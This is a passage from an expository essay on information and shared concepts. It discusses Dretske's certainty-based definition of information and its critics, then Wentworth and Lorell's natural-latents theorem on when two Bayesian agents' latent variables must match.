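Dretske's probabilities describe lawful connections between things, not opinions. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in but not about another, equally warm room, because it would give the same reading if the other room cooled down. The orbiting rock may carry information about the Earth, but it has no beliefs that this information could produce. Dretske explains belief in physical terms too, as an internal structure that acquired through learning the role of carrying certain information. This excludes the rock more convincingly than grouping its states does, but it depends on the structure's history as well as its present condition.

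Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because, with any lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, the same problem as in the lottery. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold.

With a countable list of possibilities, whether a probability equals 1 depends only on which possibilities have positive weight, not on how much. The requirement therefore doesn't depend on the exact prior, though Dretske doesn't emphasise this in the summary. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss carries the information about which it is, whether the prior odds were even or a million to one. The model class still matters, because the fuel gauge carries no information if a stuck needle is among the possibilities. One therefore has to decide which alternatives are relevant, which Dretske's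 book discusses in response to sceptics.

Under Dretske's definition, as under the others that require certainty, no number of heads can carry the information that a coin is A and not B. In *Probability and Information* (1983), a commentary published alongside the summary, the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected that some errors have no cause that anyone can identify and remove, so a proper theory of observation has to allow for them. If Suppes is right, Dretske's standard excludes most scientific measurement.

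Another difficulty for Dretske's definition is that the information a signal carries depends on k, what the receiver already knows. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight isn't on one of the squares it could have moved to. If the player already knows that other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares, this signal carries the information that the knight is on that one. To someone who doesn't know this, the same signal carries only the information that the knight isn't on the first square. In a similar case from Jaeger (2004), one person learns from Jenny's familiar knock that she has arrived, but the knock doesn't carry that information to someone who saw her walk up to the door.

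Dretske insists that this doesn't make information subjective, because k is "dischargeable by recursive applications of the definition". The player knows about the other squares from earlier signals, which carried their information relative to what the player knew before that, and so on. The requirements on k are also stricter than those on a prior, since k has to be knowledge. A player who wrongly believes that the other squares are full doesn't receive the information about the knight, however confident they are.

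But the recursion must end at a first signal, which has to make something certain for a receiver that knows nothing, not even whether its senses work. That seems possible only if somebody has first dismissed faulty senses as an irrelevant alternative. Dretske's account therefore replaces the receiver's prior opinions with facts about the world, but still depends on a decision about which possibilities are relevant.

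### Concepts that different agents must share

One can let agents have different hypotheses and ask which of their concepts must match, instead of looking for knowledge without any agent. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. They may explain what they observe by different *latents*, variables that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

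Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. This condition is called *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice gets her guarantee if and only if her latent also meets a condition called *redundancy*, which means that either observable is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and X₁ and X₂ are two tosses. The type of coin is a natural latent because either toss reveals it and, once it is known, neither toss gives any further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated portions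 are nearly independent.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob may use. Bob may use X₁ or X₂, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

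The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, then tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000. She notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves on average only 0.058 bits of doubt about which side came up more often in the first. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most twice that doubt, or roughly 0.12 bits.

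### What the agents must already agree on

Natural latents help with the earlier problem that regrouping hypotheses can change an agent's measured knowledge without changing its predictions. Suppose Alice considers coins A and B separately, and Bob blends them into one hypothesis, C. They make the same predictions, but C doesn't mediate between two batches of tosses, because the first batch still helps Bob predict the second. To get a latent that mediates, Bob has to add a variable that distinguishes A from B. If he lists A once and B twice, his latent determines Alice's, but it isn't natural, because no toss can show which copy of B is true.

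Any two natural latents for the same observables determine each other. We could therefore measure an agent's entropy drop over a natural latent and get the same figure for every agent with the same predictions.

This assumes that a natural latent exists. A batch of tosses never identifies the coin as A or B with certainty, so the coin's identity is at best an approximate natural latent, and how good the approximation is depends on how the agents divide up the tosses. With equal priors, one toss leaves 0.853 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, ten leave 0.239, and a hundred leave less than 0.0001. Alice and Bob have to agree on the division before the theorem applies. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out that most pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives the example of two cameras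 in opposite corners of a room. The room's contents should be their natural latent, but one per cent noise is enough to rule out an exact one.

Knowledge still depends on the prior even when the natural latent is perfect. X₁ determines the latent, so the probabilities of X₁ also determine the latent's probabilities. Agents who agree on the predictions must therefore already have the same prior over the latent. The agents with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 on A predict the first toss differently, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover an agent that has never considered B. The theorem can make the grouping of hypotheses less arbitrary, but not the choice of which hypotheses to include, and agents that share their predictions may all be wrong.

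Two agents can make similar predictions and still have very different natural latents. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel for messages of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output always equals the input, and the other that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−50), so they have the same model class and differ only in their priors. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But the first agent has a natural latent of a million bits, the message itself, while the second has an empty one, because it is almost certain that the input and output share no information. Each latent meets the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

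One commenter doubted that this is a flaw, since a single decisive experiment can change researchers' theory of the brain and the concepts they think in. Wentworth and Lorell later showed that one way of constructing latents limits the mismatch, though the limit weakens as the number of variables grows. Despite both points, the latents still depend on the prior.

Evidence can sometimes produce the agreement the theorem requires. Suppose our two agents don't know what share of the coins in a bag are type A, and they watch thousands of coins drawn from it, each tossed a hundred times. They will come to agree closely on the share, so they will give A and B almost the same weights before each new coin is tossed, and the coin's type will be very nearly a natural latent for both. If they have only one coin to toss, their predictions converge only as the tosses reveal its type, and by then neither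 agent has much left to learn about it.
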